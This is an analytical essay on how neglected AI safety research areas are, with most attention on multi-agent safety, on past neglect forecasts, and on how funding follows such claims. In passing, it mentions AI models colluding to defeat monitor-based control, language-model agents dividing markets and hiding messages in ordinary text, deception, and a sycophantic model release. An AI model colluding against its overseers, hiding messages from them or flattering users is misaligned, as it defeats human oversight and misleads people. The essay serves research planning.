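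Something similar may have happened in Germany, where many petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors. It calls this kind of unwanted cooperation collusion. It also describes how wanted cooperation can fail, through miscoordination between systems that share a goal or conflict between systems with different goals.

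To demonstrate miscoordination, they trained one model to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as in the United States, and another to pull to the left, following an Indian convention. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. They built this mismatch into the experiment, so we can't infer from it how often real cars would fail. To illustrate conflict, they cite a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time, though all the models tested are now old.

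Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, but warn that conflict and collusion could get worse. Collusion could also undermine other safety methods. AI control, for example, often uses one model to monitor another, and this monitoring is useless if the two models cooperate against the people in charge.

### How the claim of neglect developed

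Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sorted research by how many people and AI systems it involved. In "single/single delegation", one person or organisation gives a task to one system. In "multi/multi delegation", many people or organisations give tasks to many systems. Critch and Krueger wrote that technical research on catastrophic risk had "focussed primarily on single/single delegation".

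They thought this would become a problem soon after someone learned to delegate safely to one powerful system, because outsiders would want a share of control, the makers would want to sell copies, and competitors would try to build their own. Learning to delegate safely to one system could therefore do harm if companies released many systems before anyone understood how they would interact with each other.

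Critch and Krueger also gave the optimistic view, that people could deal with these interactions when they arose. For instance, governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. For the pessimistic view, they cited the 2010 stock market "flash crash", which resulted from competing automated trading systems. They didn't say which view was right, but thought it wise to prepare in advance. The ozone example is not very reassuring, because 14 years is a long time in AI.

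Six months later, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed cooperative AI as a field of its own in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They described the relevant earlier work as "vast" but criticised its focus. Alignment research deals mainly with what they call "vertical" problems, between an AI system and the person it serves, while cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, between parties whose interests all count, such as how to bargain, build trust and make believable promises.

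Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by whether the parties' interests conflicted completely, partly or not at all. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

Machine learning evidently paid more attention to pure conflict than neighbouring fields did. But the analysis compares how fields divide their citations, so it can't show that there was too little work on cooperation overall. Dafoe and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is better evidence of neglect. Two-player games of pure conflict are unusually easy to analyse, because researchers can compute a strategy that guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Researchers may therefore have chosen these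 games for convenience, even though most real situations offer some chance to cooperate.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues called multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They said this was because advanced multi-agent systems were still rare and even single systems had many unsolved problems. These reasons explain why there was little research, but they don't show that there was too little, since it may have been sensible to leave the problem until such systems became common.

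The report has 44 authors from universities, AI companies and non-profits, so the concern extends beyond one small group. But the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published it, is a charity that funds this kind of research and has an interest in the conclusion. Neither this report nor the two from 2020 measured how much safety research on interacting systems already existed.

### What the specialists' ratings show

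In the 2025 survey, O'Brien and colleagues had one category for multi-agent interactions and another for cooperative AI and mechanism design. Mechanism design is the study of rules that give self-interested parties a reason to behave well. The two categories received very different scores:

| Topic | Rank of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multi-agent interactions** | | | | |
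| Metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 |
| Security | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6 or 7 |
| Safety and emergent abilities | 11 | 4.57 | 3.86 | 7 |
| Transparency and communication | 16 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 or 5 |
| Collusion and collective behaviour | 17 | 4.43 | 3.80 | 5 or 7 |
| Network effects and instability | 18 | 4.33 | 3.83 | 6 |
| **Cooperative AI and mechanism design** | | | | |
| Incentives between agents | 56 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4 |
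| Human-AI collaboration | 57 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 4 or 5 |
| Mechanism design and communication | 64 | 2.80 | 3.50 | 4 or 5 |

All six multi-agent topics ranked 18th or higher, which is impressive even though only 76 of the 105 topics had enough ratings to be ranked. O'Brien and colleagues emphasise that all six came in the top 30 of 105, and say that only the category of domain-specific evaluations matched this. But one domain-specific evaluation had too few ratings to be ranked, and all five topics in another category, the science of evaluation, also made the top 30.

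Respondents chose a category that matched their expertise and then rated the topics within it. No multi-agent topic received more than seven ratings, so largely the same seven people probably produced all six scores. The scores are therefore probably not independent evidence, and the raters may have favoured their own subject. With so few ratings, one more person answering "neutral" to both questions about metrics and evaluations would have moved that topic from 7th to a tie for 14th. Raters agreed more closely about multi-agent security, which had the second-smallest spread of any ranked topic.

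Importance accounts for most of the gap between the two categories. The multi-agent topics average 4.4 for importance and the cooperative AI topics 3.0, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 for tractability. The survey's wording may have contributed, because a question about preventing severe harm is a better fit for research on how systems fail than for research on how they could work together. Different people may also have rated the two categories.

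The labels are unreliable too. The multi-agent topic on transparency, which came 16th, covers how agents' openness affects their willingness to cooperate, and one of its example papers is *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. The low scores are therefore evidence against spending the next $10 million on mechanism design and incentives, but not against all the work called cooperative AI.

### How much safety work there is

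The area accounts for only 45 papers (1.9%) in the three-conference count and 19 (0.9%) in Silva and Oduro's. The 2025 review of research agendas lists 12 papers on theory for aligning several AI systems and 12 on tools for doing so, compared with 44 on sparse coding alone.

The same review's estimate of 20 to 25 people for this work may be too high, because the review names at least five researchers under both headings. On the other hand, Arb Research left security out of the review, so it omits anyone working on multi-agent security, the specialists' second-favourite multi-agent topic.

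The area's main specialist funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation, is also small. It began with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, according to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. Its published grants include $150,974 to New York University for research on agents that adapt quickly to new teammates. It also supports doctoral students, and its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* includes a project on the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate covertly.

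Granted AI reports 240 applications for those fellowships, 35% more than in 2025. Many applicants may have been suited to other subjects, but the area seems to be short of money or supervisors rather than interested students.

Funding increased considerably in June 2026, when the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of AI agents deployed by different people or companies. The call covered realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor and control many agents at once. Each project could receive up to $1 million over one or two years, and the funders planned to choose the winners in the autumn.

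If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 25 people for two years, about as many as work in the whole area according to the headcounts. The increase in researchers will be smaller if winners spend heavily on computing or already work on the subject.

The sum and the timescale also match the survey's question about an extra $10 million over two years. The specialists' high ratings are therefore a good argument for the 2026 call, but a weaker one for a second call of the same size. To decide on a second call, a funder would need to know how many good proposals the first could not fund.

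### What happens when the border is wider

There is much more research if we count all work on interacting agents. Dafoe and colleagues trace the subject back to the 1970s, through work on auctions, negotiation, disaster response and the management of shared resources. More recent work includes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error in the same environment. Critch scored this as a separate area in his 2020 essay. Companies also build agent frameworks, software for running teams of AI agents.

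The conference counts don't show how large this wider field is, but an invented figure can show how much the border matters. The three conferences accepted 53,466 papers that the count did not label as safety research. Suppose 1% of them, or 535, were about interacting agents. The result then depends on how many of the 535 we accept as relevant to safety:

| Share of the 535 papers counted as relevant | Multi-agent papers | Share of all safety papers |
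|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 72 | 3.1% |
| 50% | 313 | 12.1% |
| All | 580 | 20.3% |

Multi-agent and cooperative AI safety is the second-largest area of safety research, after interpretability, if all the papers are relevant, but it remains one of the smaller areas if 5% are. The true number of papers could easily be well above 535, especially since economists and game theorists mostly publish elsewhere. Someone could replace the 1% with a measured figure by searching the public list of accepted papers for terms such as "multi-agent" and reading a sample of the results.

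Agent frameworks show why relevance varies so much. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which sets out the terms of the 2026 call, says that most current cases involve a team of agents under one owner. That owner has a strong reason to stop the agents from interfering with one another, and will pay for the research. In the petrol station case, both owners profit from the collusion and only their customers lose, so even a huge commercial effort on agent teams might not help those customers.

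The border between multi-agent safety and other areas of safety research is also unclear. Hammond and colleagues point out that a growing number of proposals for safer AI, such as debate between models, involve several systems. A study of whether two debating models might collude could reasonably count as either scalable oversight or multi-agent safety.

### Does the wider research help with safety?

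Economics offers the best evidence that counts of AI safety papers miss relevant work. O'Brien and colleagues include a 2020 article on pricing algorithms in the *American Economic Review* among their example papers for collusion between AI agents. A count of AI safety papers would miss this article, though it deals directly with the problem in the petrol station example. Regulators also have long experience of markets where automated systems interact, and Hammond and colleagues recommend learning from them.

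Technical methods can carry over as well. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of counterfactual regret minimisation. Researchers developed it for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, but it later improved results in games where players share some interests.

The case against is that those games are very different from the systems people now use. Many researchers have built methods that reward agents for cooperating or that influence how other agents learn. But Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there had "yet to be any real transfer" of these methods to agents based on language models. The methods had worked mainly with simple agents in simple environments. Some also require every agent to use the same learning algorithm, or one designer to be able to change all the agents' goals, and competing companies would be unlikely to agree to either.

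Some of the research could make things worse. Dafoe and colleagues warn that skills for cooperation can also help agents exclude outsiders or coerce others. In the petrol station example, two systems that were better at building trust would more easily keep prices high.

These arguments are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of research. Older work has been quite good at explaining and detecting failures, such as price collusion, but as of 2025 it had done much less to provide remedies for modern AI agents. This roughly fits the survey, in which specialists rated multi-agent evaluations and security far above incentives and mechanism design.

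The evidence on remedies is nearly two years old, and researchers have since turned to language models. *Colosseum* (2026), on auditing groups of AI agents for collusion, cites studies of language-model agents that divide markets between themselves or hide messages in ordinary text. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a post about the infrastructure such agents would need to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues wanted links with social science, and there are signs of these too. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for example, cites both their agenda and John Darley and Bibb Latané, psychologists known for studying why bystanders fail to help in an emergency.

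### In which senses is it neglected at the end of 2026?

| Sense of "neglected" | Safety of interacting AI systems | All research on interacting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Small in absolute terms | Yes | No |
| Small for its importance | Probably | Probably not |
| High marginal return | Plausible for evaluations and security | Doubtful for mechanism design |
| Behind on progress | Probably, especially on remedies | Varies by subject |
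| Short of the right work | Yes, on agents with different owners | Yes, on modern AI agents |

The best-supported claim is that the area is small, since the paper counts and both headcounts support it. It is less certain that the area is small for its importance, because the evidence of importance comes largely from about seven specialists and a report from a funder with a stake in the area. But interpretability has at least 100 people and multi-agent safety has 11 to 25, so multi-agent safety would still be small for its importance even if it were only a quarter as important as interpretability.

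That comparison assumes that the headcount includes nearly all the relevant researchers. If another 100 economists and computer scientists do work that is just as useful for safety, the advantage disappears. A funder could check by asking people who work on multi-agent safety which outside papers they have used in the past year. If they named dozens, the wider field should count for much more than the conference labels suggest.

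Whether additional funding has a high return depends on what it funds. A new test of whether agents from different companies collude has good support in the survey, and companies have little reason to pay for it. A new method for rewarding cooperation in a simple game has much less support, though it might also be labelled "cooperative AI". The 2026 call accounts for this by including the question of whether commercial interests are likely to solve the problem anyway.

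Future growth will probably be uneven for the same reason. As companies deploy more agents, they will spend more on making their own agents work together, and papers on multi-agent systems could increase quickly. Research on harm to outsiders, such as the petrol stations' customers, could still be neglected unless regulators make the agents' owners responsible for that harm or funders continue to pay for the research.

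## Have earlier judgements of neglect held up?

Two sets of judgements, from 2020 and 2022, have held up fairly well. The researchers could mostly tell crowded areas from small ones, and several areas they expected to grow have grown. But we can compare only a few of these judgements with data, and the 2020 set left out some areas that have since become prominent.

### Critch's scores

In November 2020, Critch scored ten research areas for how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. A high neglect score means he thought progress was far behind need. He also scored how much contributions to each area would help prevent an existential catastrophe, and how much a researcher could learn about that problem from the area. All the scores are out of 10.

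| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changing conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
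| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning, which includes RLHF, teaches AI systems what people want. Computational social choice is the design of algorithms for group decisions, such as voting rules. Accountability research makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do.

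Every area's neglect score falls from 2015 to 2020 and again from 2020 to 2030. The average drops from 6.5 to 4.6 and then to 2.8, so Critch expected neglect to decline about half as fast after 2020 as before. He forecast the largest falls, four points each, for interpretability and multi-agent reinforcement learning. He thought multi-agent reinforcement learning would keep growing because interacting agents give learning algorithms a useful series of challenges. He expected the score for agent foundations to change little because academic work on it had hardly grown.

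He did not say what evidence would justify a 2 rather than a 4, so even in 2030 nobody can simply mark the forecasts right or wrong. The best available test is whether papers have grown most in the areas whose scores he forecast would fall most.

### Comparing the forecasts with growth in papers

Only four of the ten areas have a usable yearly series. For interpretability and agent foundations, we can use the yearly shares that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences, although their interpretability series includes monitoring. For fairness, the nearest series is their count of all AI ethics papers, 42% of which were on fairness and discrimination. For preference learning, we can use the keyword search for RLHF and related methods, which starts in 2021.

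The next step is to rank the areas by growth and by forecast fall. The fall can be measured in points or as a percentage of the 2020 score. A ranking by points is biased against preference learning, which started at 1, so it could fall by only one point.

| Area | Papers per year | Growth (rank) | Forecast fall in points (rank) | Forecast fall in % (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 25 in 2021, 1,777 in 2025 | 71-fold (1) | 1 (joint 2) | 100% (1) |
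| Interpretability | About 19 in 2020, 423 in 2025 | 22-fold (2) | 4 (1) | 67% (2) |
| Fairness | 318 in 2020, 1,213 in 2025 | 3.8-fold (3) | 1 (joint 2) | 33% (3) |
| Agent foundations | About 6 in 2020, 8 in 2025 | 1.3-fold (4) | 1 (joint 2) | 13% (4) |

The forecast falls are in exactly the same order as the growth in papers when the falls are measured as percentages (Spearman's rank correlation is 1), but the match is weak when they are measured in points (about 0.26). A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship.

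The ten conferences accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so fairness grew only slightly faster than the conferences overall, and agent foundations' share of papers fell by more than half. Interpretability ranks second in growth whether we use Silva and Oduro's figures or the narrow keyword search, which shows 9.5-fold growth from 2021 to 2025.

Four areas are too few to prove much. There are 24 ways to order them, so a random forecast would match perfectly about 4% of the time, and we tried two ways of measuring the fall in neglect, which makes a chance match more likely. A simple rule, that the least neglected areas in 2020 would grow fastest, would also have done well. It gives the order preference learning, fairness, interpretability, agent foundations, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the actual order. Critch's forecast improves on this rule only by putting interpretability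 ahead of fairness.

The other four-point fall that was forecast, for multi-agent reinforcement learning, remains untested because the conference counts cover only the safety of interacting systems, a small part of that field. Searching the public lists of accepted papers for "multi-agent reinforcement learning" each year would add it as a fifth area.

### Why more papers may not mean less neglect

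Because Critch scored progress relative to need, an area could gain thousands of papers and still become more neglected. Suppose his score of 6 for interpretability meant that the field had made 40% of the progress it needed, and his forecast of 2 meant it would reach 80% by 2030. For the forecast to hold, total progress would have to double if the need stayed the same, or quadruple if more capable AI doubled the need.

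We can't tell from the number of papers which of these has happened. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, most of which its compiler thought were not substantive. The compiler was new to the field and had an AI model read and summarise the papers, so this is only an impression. But even if it is too harsh, the 22-fold growth in interpretability papers probably includes some that added little.

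Critch's reason for valuing interpretability makes the 2030 forecast even harder to judge. He thought its most important use might be to help rival institutions and countries understand one another's AI systems well enough to make agreements about them. Anthropic examining its own models before release doesn't meet that need, so he could accept that interpretability has many papers and still consider it far behind what is needed.

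The forecast for agent foundations, a fall in neglect from 8 to 7, may even be in the wrong direction. The number of papers has barely changed, which seems to fit the forecast. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he credited with about half of the area's progress, has since turned away from research. Unless others have made up for that loss, the area is probably more neglected now than in 2020.

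### What the commenters disputed

The researchers who commented on Critch's essay hardly challenged his neglect scores, but several doubted that companies would do enough work in the areas he scored as least neglected, such as robustness and preference learning.

Critch believed that more research on robustness would mostly help companies release products sooner. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so better research would make the released systems more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much to companies that it is roughly correct to treat it as the only factor, and that they release a system once it is reliable enough. If Christiano is right, more robustness research could be valuable even though companies already pay for a lot of it.

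Rohin Shah agreed that commercial incentives were strong, but still estimated a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI systems that don't try to do what people want, if nobody motivated by the long-term future intervened. He was more optimistic than Critch about governance, and thought preference learning could help companies meet future regulations, for example by stopping AI systems from posing as human. Another commenter, Nisan, worried that the market would produce only enough alignment to pass internal product reviews and avoid immediate lawsuits. Critch did not reply to either of them in the thread.

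The 71-fold growth in papers suggests that Critch was right about how much work companies would want. He had written that he expected preference learning to "take off", as he had expected deep learning to in 2011. The growth doesn't show whether the work is good enough. OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o and corrected it only afterwards, which is a mild example of Nisan's worry.

Christiano also asked why Critch put so much weight on interactions between many people and AI systems. Sammy Martin, who was researching how learning agents vote, answered that people shouldn't put all their hopes on aligning each system with its user when "plan B is relatively neglected". Christiano said he wasn't arguing for that, but asking why plan B would be more important even before considering neglect. Critch replied that giving everyone an AI that serves them well could increase competition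 and political instability. He thought the most likely causes of an existential catastrophe were problems other than individual systems having the wrong goals. They therefore disagreed about importance, which counting papers could not have resolved.

Martin also knew of only a few papers on how learning agents behave in social dilemmas and repeated votes, and asked whether work on better voting rules for them would count as computational social choice. Neglect of this work is forecast to fall from 4 to 0 if it belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, but only from 5 to 4 if it belongs to computational social choice.

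### The 2022 Pragmatic AI Safety ratings

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside (2022), in the fifth post of their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, rated 12 areas for importance, neglectedness and tractability on a scale from one to three. Unlike Critch, they mostly judged neglect by how many people and how much money an area had. They gave seven areas the highest neglectedness rating:

- models that avoid gaining unnecessary power
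- honest AI
- moral decision-making
- automated research in moral philosophy
- machine learning for defence against cyberattacks
- machine learning for forecasting
- cooperative AI

They worked on some of these subjects themselves, including power and forecasting. They were therefore well placed to know who else was active, but they also had a reason to want more attention for those subjects.

Honest AI, which aims for models that output only what they hold to be true, is the easiest area to follow because Hendrycks and Woodside made a forecast about it. They thought the idea would be easy to sell to machine learning researchers, so its neglect would "probably decrease soon". *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), the post behind the three-conference count, reports essentially no papers on scheming and deception in the early years of the count, but some in later years. Google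 DeepMind now works on the subject too, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a paper by DeepMind researchers on the difficulty of evaluating deception detectors.

The forecast therefore seems right in direction, but the 34 papers up to 2026 are only 1.5% of the safety papers in that count. Some relevant work is probably in other categories. For example, a method that finds lies in a model's activations could count as interpretability. Papers on truthfulness are in a separate class outside safety, but most of these papers may not belong with honest AI, because Hendrycks and Woodside distinguish honesty from truthfulness, which also requires the model's beliefs to be accurate.

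Cooperative AI has changed less since 2022, when it was described as having few researchers. A commenter objected that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone, and asked whether any of that work helped to reduce existential risk. Counts of multi-agent safety research still differ depending on whether they include such work. Under the narrow definition, which excludes it, the 2022 description remains accurate, because the area still has few papers and researchers.

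They gave cooperative AI their lowest rating for tractability, which may help explain the slow growth. They said meaningful research on several agents making a series of decisions was especially difficult. Three years later, Hammond and colleagues were still largely mapping the problem, listing seven risk factors that included information asymmetries, network effects and difficulties in making commitments. The $10 million funding call in 2026 was too recent to affect the paper counts.

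### Judging present effort and predicting growth

The experts were good at judging which areas were already large. Critch called fairness a popular area and accountability a very small one. Silva and Oduro found 1,778 papers from 2020 to 2025 on fairness and discrimination but only 194 on accountability and transparency, or 372 including auditing. Hendrycks and Woodside gave the lowest neglectedness rating to adversarial robustness and transparency (their term for interpretability). The three-conference count has far more papers on these two areas than on scheming or multi-agent safety. Most of those papers came out after 2022, but adversarial robustness was already the largest safety area in 2020–2022.

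Earlier judgements differed more on interpretability. Critch gave it 6 out of 10 for neglect in 2020, and two years later Hendrycks and Woodside described it as highly funded, with a large community. Both judgements are defensible, because Critch was comparing progress with need, while Hendrycks and Woodside counted researchers and money, including tens of millions of dollars from the US defence research agency DARPA. A funder who had read only one of these judgements could easily have been wrong about neglect in the other sense.

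Commercial demand seems to be a useful guide to growth, but these judgements don't indicate how large that growth would be. Preference learning's score could fall by only one point, although the number of papers on it grew 71-fold. A numerical forecast of papers or researchers would have been much more informative.

Critch's table also couldn't predict the growth of areas it didn't include. He limited it to subjects on which groups were already working and publishing. One commenter, Koen Holtman, pointed out that it omitted corrigibility, research on AI systems that let people correct them. It also had no row for red-teaming, safeguards, dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring or scheming. Together, these make up 627 of the 2,328 safety papers (27%) in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*. Anyone making a similar table today could add a row for "areas not listed here" and forecast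 its share of papers in 2030.

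## Do claims of neglect change where funding goes?

Claims of neglect probably influence some grants, but there is little evidence that published surveys or paper counts caused the largest recent shifts in funding. Governments supplied most of the new money for evaluations, probably for political and legal reasons. The largest philanthropic funder chose the topics for its 2025 call before the most detailed survey came out, and says it expanded because safety research had become more tractable. But specialists can also influence funders in private, and funders can influence what specialists consider important.

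### From a claim to a paper

In the simplest case, experts call an area neglected, a funder issues a request for proposals, researchers win grants and publish papers, and the next survey or count shows that the area has grown. Each step takes time. In late October 2024, O'Brien and colleagues began consulting experts about which topics to include in their survey, which they published in May 2025. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy promised decisions on applications within roughly two months and expected a typical project to last between six months and two years.

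Together, those steps take 15 to 33 months, not counting the time a funder needs to write a call for proposals or the time a conference needs to review the paper. Some funders are also slower. The Frontier Model Forum named 11 AI Safety Fund grant winners about a year after it asked for proposals.

Other funders have become much faster. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. A funder that moves this quickly but relies on paper counts could make many more grants in an area before papers from the first grants appear in those counts.

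### How funders can overshoot

Suppose an area produces 20 papers a year and the right number would be 100. Four funders notice the gap, and each pays for the missing 80 without telling the others. The area then produces

20 + 4 × 80 = 340 papers a year,

which is 3.4 times the right number. If the funders had shared their plans, each could have paid for 20 papers and the area would have reached exactly 100.

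A single funder can also overshoot because of delay. If it reviews the area every year but new papers take two years to appear, it will see only 20 papers at its first two reviews and pay for another 80 each time. The area ends up with 180. In general,

final papers = current papers + (funders × rounds before results appear × gap),

so four uncoordinated funders with the same delay would bring the total to 660.

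The example assumes that money can always buy more papers. If the area has only enough researchers to write another 60, it will stop at 80 papers however much funders spend, and the rest of the money will raise salaries or attract people from other areas. With fewer than 100 papers, the area will still look neglected and may attract even more money. Funders could also make the opposite mistake of each expecting the others to pay, which would leave the area at 20 papers.

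Some evidence suggests that real funders overlap. The announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main supporters of FAR.AI. They may have paid for different things, because FAR.AI planned to double its staff of 15 researchers, start a governance team, set up fellowships and internships, and hold more workshops. An outsider can't tell from the total whether any of the money was unnecessary.

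A lack of staff to assess grants may currently be a bigger problem than overshoot. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving says that hiring one fewer person usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter found this puzzling and named five organisations that could each use an extra $10 million, including Apollo Research and METR.

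The grantmaker gave several reasons why good organisations might still lack money. They might want to diversify their funders, or be waiting for Coefficient Giving to find time to assess them. They might have good uses for more money, but not good enough to beat other grants. Or they might already have won a large grant that others hadn't heard about. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of these reasons applied to each applicant. That would help prevent both mistakes in the example, since the second funder would know whether it was filling a real gap.

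Coordination will matter more as funding grows. According to the same post, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, and a new grantmaker is expected to direct more than $30 million in their first year. That is three times the size of the 2026 call for multi-agent research. A single grantmaker who wrongly believes a small area is neglected could therefore greatly expand it.

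### Why funding for evaluations rose

Evaluations are the strongest case of a highly rated area that later received a lot of money. The 2026 history of the field lists no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024, then about $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025:

| Source | $ millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 | 38% |
| Australia's AI safety institute | 19.7 | 20% |
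| US institute at NIST, the federal standards agency | 10.0 | 10% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10.0 | 10% |
| EU AI Office | 9.8 | 10% |
| AI Safety Fund | 9.2 | 10% |
| Open Philanthropy | 1.5 | 2% |

Canada, Australia and the EU account for $66 million, or 68% of the total. These are stated budgets rather than payments to researchers. Canada's covers five years, at about $7.3 million a year, and Australia's covers four, at about $4.9 million a year. The sudden rise therefore comes partly from counting several years' money at once.

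Some of the money paid for other work. One AI Safety Fund grant went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming, and another to the California Institute of Technology for detecting biological threats. Projects listed in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include a benchmark toolkit, but also defences against malicious prompts and two studies of multi-agent systems. If the $10 million in the table paid for these projects, some of it belongs under multi-agent safety.

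The starting point of zero is misleading too. ARC Evals was already testing models in 2022, so somebody must have paid for evaluations before 2024. The table also leaves out Britain's £100 million for its institute, which the history counts as field-building. Funding for evaluations clearly grew, but the growth probably started earlier and was more gradual than the table suggests.

Politics is the most likely direct cause of the government share. Governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 to discuss AI safety. In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop common thresholds for severe risks. They can't apply these thresholds without a way to measure what models can do. The EU also needed technical staff because its AI Act placed obligations on the makers of general-purpose models from August 2025.

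New models helped create this political interest. ChatGPT made AI a public issue in late 2022, and ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. More capable models also gave evaluators more to test.

Expert claims may have influenced funding indirectly, since researchers had warned about dangerous capabilities for years before ministers took an interest. However, the 2025 survey came too late to explain the grants and budgets of 2024. O'Brien and colleagues called evaluations undercapitalised in May 2025, but their respondents had answered between December and early March, before much of the new money could have had any effect.

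The funders mostly explain their grants by citing the importance of the research. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* calls independent research, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities, critical to developing AI safely. An area can be critical without being neglected, so this doesn't show that the fund was responding to a claim of neglect.

Comparing evaluations with multi-agent safety makes it less likely that expert opinion was the main cause of the funding for evaluations. Specialists rated both highly in the 2025 survey, but no regulators needed results from multi-agent safety, and its largest known funding call, in June 2026, offered only $10 million. One comparison is weak evidence, especially as multi-agent systems became common later, but it suggests that high ratings alone don't bring in as much money as evaluations received.

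### Open Philanthropy's $40 million call

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research, and said it could spend substantially more if it received enough good applications. It listed 21 research areas, starred the eight it most wanted to fund, and said it would set a high bar for three others.

| Group | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
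| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour by language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues can't have shaped this list, because applications closed on 15 April 2025 and the survey came out in May. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a later version of the page, says that the form stayed open until 15 July for resubmissions and a few late applications, so the survey could have influenced some final decisions.

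Open Philanthropy drew up the list with its technical advisors. It wanted areas where research offered high leverage for understanding and controlling AI, but it admitted that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Favoring familiar areas is a sensible way to avoid funding bad proposals, since evaluators can judge work they understand. But it also disadvantages neglected areas, because grantmakers are less likely to have experience in areas where few people have worked.

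A third of the list concerned model transparency. This is mostly interpretability, already the largest area by number of conference papers, so the list doesn't look like a search for small areas. No area was specifically about multi-agent safety, though two touched on it through collusion between AI systems and hidden messages between models. The funder set a high bar for funding more transparent model designs, conceptual research and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. People who think the field has overlooked whole approaches to alignment would probably have starred the last two.

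Neglect did affect which interpretability research Open Philanthropy asked for. In its call, it described sparse autoencoders as the most widely studied way to find the concepts a model represents, and asked for methods that went beyond them. It could therefore put a lot of money into a large area while steering researchers away from the most studied technique.

Open Philanthropy published a long guide with the call and also posted it on a forum for alignment researchers as *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* (2025). One commenter thought the guide put too little emphasis on alignment itself, meaning building a system that does what its developer intends. They wanted more work on training models with better oversight and on discouraging models from pursuing long-term goals through hidden shortcuts. They accepted that this work would produce fewer papers per dollar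 and suited AI companies better, but thought academics should still attempt it.

Another commenter doubted that philanthropists needed to pay for this, arguing that companies would develop the methods anyway if they improved ordinary models, and probably wouldn't use them otherwise. The first commenter replied that one of these methods would work badly if companies first tried it when problems appeared, but much better if they had already refined it through practice. They disagreed mainly about what companies would do without the grants, which they couldn't learn from a survey of importance or a count of papers.

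According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped the funder increase its technical safety grantmaking from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The $111 million increase is nearly three times what the call originally offered, but the letter doesn't separate grants made through the call from others. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, reports that the call funded a $1.1 million grant for Redwood Research to work with outside researchers.

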